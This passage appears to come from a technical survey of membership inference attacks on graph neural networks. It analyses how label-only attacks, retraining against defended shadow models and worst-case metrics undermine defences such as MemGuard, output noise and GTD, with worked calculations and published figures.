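Some output defences leave every predicted label unchanged. An attacker can then ignore the probabilities and call a node a member whenever the model predicts its class correctly, because models are usually right more often about the nodes they trained on. If members and non-members are equally numerous, the share of correct guesses is

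$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{A_{\text{train}} - A_{\text{test}}}{2},$$

where $A_{\text{train}}$ and $A_{\text{test}}$ are the model's accuracy on members and non-members. Neither depends on the probabilities, so noise that preserves labels has no effect on this attack, whatever its scale. The attacker must know the node's true class, but needs only one query and no shadow model.

Noise that changes a few labels can slightly help the attacker, because it mostly changes uncertain predictions. In the earlier two-class example with σ = 0.2, if the model is right about every member, the noise lowers accuracy by about 0.2 percentage points for typical members and 1.0 for typical non-members. This widens the accuracy gap between them by about 0.8 points.

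### MemGuard's guarantee and what it leaves out

*MemGuard* guarantees that no label changes and that the average change to a posterior stays within a budget ε. The operator first trains a defence classifier $g$, which takes a posterior $y$ and estimates the probability that the record is a member. Each query then goes through two phases.

1. The operator searches for the smallest change $r$ that makes $g(y + r) = 0.5$, so that the defence classifier can only guess. The result must still be a valid posterior with the same top class.
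2. The operator releases $y + r$ with probability $p = \min(\varepsilon / \lVert r \rVert_1,\, 1)$ and the true posterior otherwise. Here $\lVert r \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute changes to the entries.

Suppose the first phase turns 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 into 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. The changes add up to 0.4, so with a budget of 0.3 the operator releases the altered posterior with probability 0.75. The operator does not know which classifier the attacker will use, and relies on the tendency of changes that mislead one classifier to mislead similar ones.

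The first-phase search stops just after the defence classifier $g$ changes its prediction. A posterior that $g$ had classified as a member's therefore ends up slightly on the non-member side of the decision boundary, and an attacker with an exact copy of $g$ could reverse the predictions. Such a copy would be hard to obtain because the operator trains $g$ on the real members.

The defence worked well against attacks that read the probabilities. On Location, a dataset of places people visited, a budget of about 0.8 reduced every attack tested to random guessing. Two of those attacks were designed with the defence in mind. In one, the attacker trained on both altered and clean probabilities, and in the other, rounded each probability to one decimal place.

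The label attack was not among them, but the published accuracies are enough to calculate how well it would have done. Texas100 contains hospital records, and CH-MNIST contains tissue images.

| Dataset | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Neural-network attack, no defence | Label attack, with or without MemGuard (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 100% | 60.3% | 73.0% | 69.8% |
| Texas100 | 99.98% | 51.6% | 68.9% | 74.2% |
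| CH-MNIST | 99.0% | 72.0% | 62.9% | 63.5% |

On two of the three datasets, checking whether the predicted label is right would have beaten the neural-network attack even before the operator added any noise. Another attack tested received each record's label, presumably the true one, along with the posterior. The output still contained enough information for this attack to be right about 70% of the time on Location, but the trained classifier failed to use it, and its accuracy also fell to 50%.

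Later work tested MemGuard with attacks of this kind. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020) uses the term "confidence masking" for defences that only obscure the probabilities, and reports that MemGuard barely affected its attacks. *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models* (2020) argues that testing a defence only with neural-network attacks is not enough. It proposes metric-based attacks, which compare a single quantity, such as the confidence or entropy of a prediction, with a separate threshold for each class. The simplest metric is whether the prediction is correct, which MemGuard cannot change.

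### Returning only the label

If the probabilities reveal membership, an operator could withhold them. He et al. tested this for a GraphSAGE model trained on Cora-full, a larger version of Cora with 70 classes. The accuracy of their strongest attack fell from 76.7% to 53.7%.

That attack's classifier received the class predicted from the node's features alone and the class predicted from its 2-hop subgraph. It did not receive the true class, which a real attacker might know, so its inputs didn't show whether either prediction was right. He and colleagues left attacks designed to use only labels to future work.

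Their overfitting figures suggest that such attacks would have done better on other graphs. Applied to GraphSAGE's accuracy gaps with 2-hop queries, the formula gives an estimated attack accuracy of 58% on Lastfm and 63% on CiteSeer for an attacker who saw only labels and knew the true classes. This attacker's advantage over guessing would have been about three-fifths that of the attack on full posteriors.

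Conti, Picek and colleagues (2022), in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Node-Level Graph Neural Networks*, designed an attack that extracts more from labels by sending many queries about each node. The attacker knows the node's true class, its direct neighbours and their features, and

1. queries the model with the node alone, replacing varying shares of its features with the largest or smallest possible value;
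2. repeats this with the neighbours attached, removing their edges one at a time;
3. records whether each predicted label is correct, for the node and for its neighbours;
4. adds the node's true class and its number of neighbours, and gives everything to a classifier trained on a shadow model.

The table compares this attack on GCNs with the simple label attack and with the best of four earlier attacks that use posteriors. The simple label attack's accuracy is again calculated from the formula. Cora_ML is a variant of Cora, and DBLP is another citation graph.

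| Graph | Correct label only (calculated) | Conti and colleagues | Best posterior attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora_ML | 59.4% | 61.3% | 69.3% |
| CiteSeer | 56.6% | 59.9% | 55.9% |
| DBLP | 56.9% | 59.3% | 53.4% |
| PubMed | 52.0% | 59.6% | 50.7% |

The extra queries add little on Cora_ML and much more on PubMed, where the accuracy gap is small. The attack also beats the earlier posterior attacks on three of the four graphs, but it uses the true class and they did not. The result does not show that labels reveal more than posteriors, because a posterior includes the label, and an attacker who has posteriors and knows the true class can do everything the label attack does.

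Conti and colleagues did not test the attack against output noise or NSD. Noise that preserves labels would have no effect on it. NSD would change some answers, but not those to queries with $k$ or fewer neighbours, which the attacker already sends when removing edges. They did test four techniques that reduce overfitting. On an overfitted GCN, the attack was right for 59.6% of nodes without any of these techniques and for 49.7% to 61.8% with the 15 combinations of them.

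Conti and colleagues also found that class labels can reveal membership when training and test nodes are sampled differently. When they drew equal numbers from each class for training but chose test nodes at random, the attack on a GAT trained on DBLP was right for 66.4% of nodes, compared with 59.4% when both sets were balanced. Under the first setup, a node from a common class is more likely to be a non-member, and adding noise to the model's output cannot hide that. According to Conti and colleagues, Olatunji and colleagues used this setup in their 2021 experiments, so some of the leakage they measured may come from the sampling.

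### Measuring confidence without seeing it

An attacker can also estimate a hidden probability by altering copies of an input and checking how easily the label changes. *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures* (2020) found that members tend to lie further than non-members from the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes, so more of a member's altered copies should keep the original label.

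Suppose a two-class model has a confidence of 0.90 for a member and 0.80 for a non-member, which correspond to gaps between the logits of 2.2 and 1.4. If random changes to the features shift this gap with a standard deviation of 2, the predicted label stays the same in 86% of queries for the member and 76% for the non-member. With 100 queries per node, each percentage has a standard error of about 4 points, so the attacker can usually tell the two apart without seeing a probability.

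Dai and Lu (2025), in *Graph-Level Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Graph Neural Networks*, use this idea on models that classify whole graphs, such as molecules. The attacker adds or subtracts small random amounts from a graph's non-zero features and counts how many altered copies keep the correct label. The attacker uses a shadow model to set the size of the changes and the number of copies that must keep the label for the graph to count as a member. The attack was right for up to 82.5% of graphs, close to the accuracy of attacks that use probabilities.

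If the operator adds fresh noise before choosing each label, an attacker can repeat a query to estimate the margin between the top two classes, as with noisy votes. Fixed noise prevents this, but the attacker can still alter the features. Limiting the number of queries is more promising, since *OSLO* (2024) notes that label-only attacks typically need many.

### Retraining on defended shadow models

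Attackers who do use the posteriors can adapt by training the attack classifier on defended ones. They train a shadow model as usual, then apply the suspected defence when they query it. For output noise, they add noise of the same scale to each shadow posterior, and for NSD, they discard neighbours at random before each shadow query. Attackers who do not know the defence's settings can train a classifier for each plausible value.

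How much an attacker gains by training against the defence depends on whether the defence distorts the answers or randomises them. In the earlier example, the attacker looks only at confidence, which averages 0.90 for members and 0.80 for non-members, so the best threshold without a defence is 0.85. The table ignores clipping and compares an attacker who keeps that threshold with one who finds a new threshold on defended shadow models.

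| Defence | Correct guesses, old threshold | Correct guesses, new threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 69% |
| Move every confidence halfway to 0.5 | 50% | 69% |
| Add Gaussian noise, σ = 0.2 | 59% | 59% |

The first defence provides no protection once the attacker retrains, although it seems perfect before then. The noise seems weaker but still protects against a retrained attacker. NSD flattens a GCN's posteriors on dense graphs and also adds variation through the choice of neighbours. Only the variation would still protect members from a retrained attack, so it matters that the 2021 attack may not have been retrained. Attackers partially recovered links under GRID, which showed that computed noise is also vulnerable.

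Wu, Wen and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Privacy Risks of Prompts in Visual Prompt Learning*, tested retraining against Gaussian noise in a different setting. A visual prompt is a pattern of pixels, learned from private images, that a customer adds to new images so that a general-purpose model can do a particular task. The provider adds the noise to the prompt before releasing it, not to a model's answers.

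Gaussian noise did not stop retrained attackers from inferring properties of the whole training set. Without noise, an attacker could always tell whether a prompt came from 500 or 2,000 images, and could infer the shares of men and of young people in face datasets with at least 80% accuracy. Noise with σ = 2 reduced the original attack's accuracy almost to that of guessing on two of these datasets. But an attacker who trained on noisy shadow prompts lost hardly any accuracy at σ = 1, and could still infer the size of the training set almost perfectly at σ = 5. The noise also made the prompts useless. On an eight-class task, their accuracy fell from 34.0% to 10.6%, below the 12.5% expected from guessing.

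Averaging probably explains this. A prompt contains 69,840 numbers, so even at σ = 5 the noise in their average has a standard deviation of only 0.02. If the size of the training set affects the whole prompt, a trained classifier can detect that effect despite very heavy noise.

By contrast, Gaussian noise with σ = 0.6 reduced membership inference attacks on the image dataset CIFAR-10 almost to guessing, and retraining the attacks on noisy prompts did not restore their performance. The prompt's accuracy was still 41.4% at that noise level, but fell to 29.7% at σ = 0.8. Gaussian noise can therefore protect against a retrained attacker when the secret concerns one record.

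There is less evidence for computed noise on graph models. *PriGraph* (Shen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses an auxiliary classifier, much as MemGuard does, to find the smallest changes to a GNN's outputs that mislead membership and link attacks. The paper reports large drops in attack accuracy and a better trade-off than other defences. Its abstract describes only score-based attacks and mentions no attacker who knows of the defence, so it is unclear whether PriGraph would withstand one. The label attack still works to the extent that PriGraph preserves labels.

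### The most exposed nodes

Average scores can hide serious harm to a few people. Suppose an attacker can identify 10 of a model's 1,000 members with certainty because the model has memorised them, but learns nothing about the other 990. The attack's AUROC is 0.505, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing. But at a false positive rate of 0.1%, the attack finds 1.1% of members, eleven times as many as guessing would. A defence that only lowered the average score could leave those ten people fully exposed.

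In the poster *Membership Inference Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, Lassila calls for a re-evaluation of earlier attacks on GNNs. Lassila cites *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, by Carlini and colleagues, for the shift from average to worst-case measures, and judges attacks by the share of members they find at false positive rates below 1%.

Lassila found that queries with different neighbourhoods expose different members, a difference that an average would hide. Combining these queries worked better than querying with the node's features alone, which makes repeated queries a further problem for NSD with fresh samples.

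Label attacks look much weaker by the same standard. The simple version flags every node that the model classifies correctly, which for the GCN on Cora_ML includes 95% of members but also 76% of non-members. To bring the false positive rate down to 1%, the attacker would have to pick flagged nodes at random, and would find only 1.2% of members. The attack by Conti and colleagues found 6.5% on the same model, while the best posterior attack found 15.7%. Noise that preserves labels could therefore still protect some of the most exposed members of that model, even though it does not affect the label attack. On PubMed, the label attack found 5.9% of members and the posterior attacks found less than 1%, so hiding the probabilities would have protected almost nobody from these attacks.

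The 2025 attacks by Lassila and colleagues meet the stricter standard, as does Yıldırım and Khosla's leakage parameter, which applies to every node. However, the published comparison between binned Laplace noise and a change in training uses only AUROC.

### Changing the training instead

Label-only attacks exploit a difference in accuracy that arises during training, so an operator may have to change the training to stop them. In the published version of *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2021) found that only differentially private training and strong L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights, meaningfully reduced leakage.

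Graph Transductive Defense (GTD), by Niu and colleagues, trains the model in two stages. A node counts as a member only if its known label was used in training. In the first stage, the operator trains the model on the known labels. Whenever the loss falls below a threshold, the operator replaces each label with a softer one that gives the correct class a probability below 1 and shares the rest among the other classes. In the second stage, the model predicts labels for the remaining nodes and continues training on those predictions, so that it fits members and non-members alike.

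The table compares GTD with LBP for GCNs. The last column shows the AUROC for an attacker who reverses GTD's scores, treating the nodes that look most like members as non-members.

| Graph | Accuracy: no defence / LBP / GTD | AUROC: no defence / LBP / GTD | AUROC against GTD, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 87% / 83% / 87% | 0.57 / 0.51 / 0.47 | 0.53 |
| CiteSeer | 73% / 70% / 72% | 0.60 / 0.51 / 0.40 | 0.60 |
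| PubMed | 84% / 69% / 84% | 0.52 / 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.50 |

Niu and colleagues count an AUROC below 0.5 as better privacy, and GTD's AUROC was on average 9.4% lower than LBP's. But an AUROC of 0.40 means that the attack ranks non-members above members 60% of the time, so an attacker can reverse the scores and get an AUROC of 0.60. On CiteSeer, reversing the scores makes the attack as strong as it was without a defence. For a GAT on the same graph, the reversed AUROC is 0.62.

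The second stage is the likely cause, because it trains the model on the non-members last. On CiteSeer, softening the labels without the second stage gave an AUROC of 0.59, while the second stage without softening gave 0.44. An attacker who trained the shadow model with GTD would presumably learn the reversed pattern, so the low scores suggest that the shadow models were trained without it.

Even after this correction, GTD gives a better trade-off between accuracy and privacy than LBP on some larger graphs. On PubMed, it matches LBP's privacy with 15 percentage points more accuracy, although the undefended model leaked little. On two graphs of Amazon products, GCNs trained with GTD classified 88% and 93% of nodes correctly, compared with 69% and 77% under LBP, and the attack's AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.52 in all four cases. On Cora and CiteSeer, LBP loses more accuracy than GTD but protects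 better against an attacker who reverses the scores.

However, retraining can reduce accuracy. Niu and colleagues also tested a method that trains one model on half of the training data and a second model on the first one's predictions for the other half. On Cora, the second model, a GCN, classified 76% of nodes correctly, compared with 88% for GTD given the same data.

GTD's second stage also requires the features and edges of the non-members during training. These are available in the transductive setting, but in the inductive setting the model is trained without the non-members that an attacker will query. The operator could use other unlabelled nodes instead, but the model would then be fitted to those nodes and not to the ones the attacker queries.
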